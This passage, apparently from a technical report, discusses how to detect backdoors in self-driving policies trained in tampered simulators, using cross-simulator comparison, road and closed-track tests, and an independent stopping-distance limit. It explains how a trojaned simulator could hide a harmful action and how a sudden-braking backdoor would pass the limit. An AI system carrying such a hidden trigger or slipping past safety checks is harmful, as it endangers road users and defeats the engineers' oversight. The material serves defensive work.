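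Moving a finished policy to another simulator can be difficult. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run their CARLA driving program in MetaDrive without substantial changes, because the two simulators provide different sensors and data formats. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco found that TCP, a driving program already trained in CARLA, consistently failed in all three of their simulators, so they retrained it on data from those simulators. That suited their experiment, but a developer who retrained a policy before checking it for a backdoor would be testing a different policy from the one intended for the car. The developer would instead have to translate the sensor data and leave the policy's weights unchanged.

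A single crash in the second simulator is little evidence of tampering, because untampered simulators often give different results for dangerous situations. It would be stronger evidence if the policy drove well in both simulators until a particular object or movement appeared, and then repeatedly made the same mistake in only one of them.

Road tests remove the simulator, so a trojan in it cannot cancel the harmful action or hide its result. They can also reveal ordinary faults that two simulators share. Whether they reveal a backdoor depends on how often the trigger occurs by chance. The most common movement trigger in the MetaDrive experiments accounted for 0.13% of passes in real traffic, so a test fleet would need about 2,300 independent passes for a 95% chance of encountering it. If the trigger is an unusual object, it might never appear on the test route, and years of driving could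 fail to reveal the backdoor.

Developers should do the riskiest of these tests on a closed track. If a search has produced a suspicious pattern, engineers can recreate it there and test the vehicle at low speed, with soft targets and a driver ready to take over.

### Safety limits that do not depend on the policy

A separate program on the vehicle can reject dangerous commands without knowing whether a backdoor caused them. For example, it could require the car to be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle:

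v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ D

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, b is the deceleration the brakes can provide, and D is the distance to the obstacle. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a stationary car 20 metres ahead, the highest permitted speed is 14.3 m/s (52 km/h). If a trigger made the policy accelerate past that speed, the limit would overrule it and brake.

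Such a rule is short enough for engineers to check by hand, and it works the same way whether or not anyone has discovered the trigger. In the laboratory test of Daze, where a small robot drove into another one, the rule would probably have prevented or softened the collision if the robot could measure the distance reliably.

The limit has to be independent of the simulator. If a perception model trained in the same trojaned simulator supplied the distance D, it might fail to detect the obstacle just when the policy accelerated. A direct measurement from radar or lidar would be safer. Engineers should also measure b by braking the real car, since a simulator with a false friction value could make the limit too permissive.

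Some dangerous actions would still get through. One of the backdoors in the MetaDrive experiments made the car brake suddenly, which always satisfies a rule about stopping in time but could cause a rear-end crash. A second rule could forbid hard braking when the road ahead looks clear, but it might then block a necessary emergency stop if the sensors had missed a pedestrian. Sharp turns need a rule about the space beside the car. On busy city streets, few limits are strict enough to help but loose enough to let the car move.
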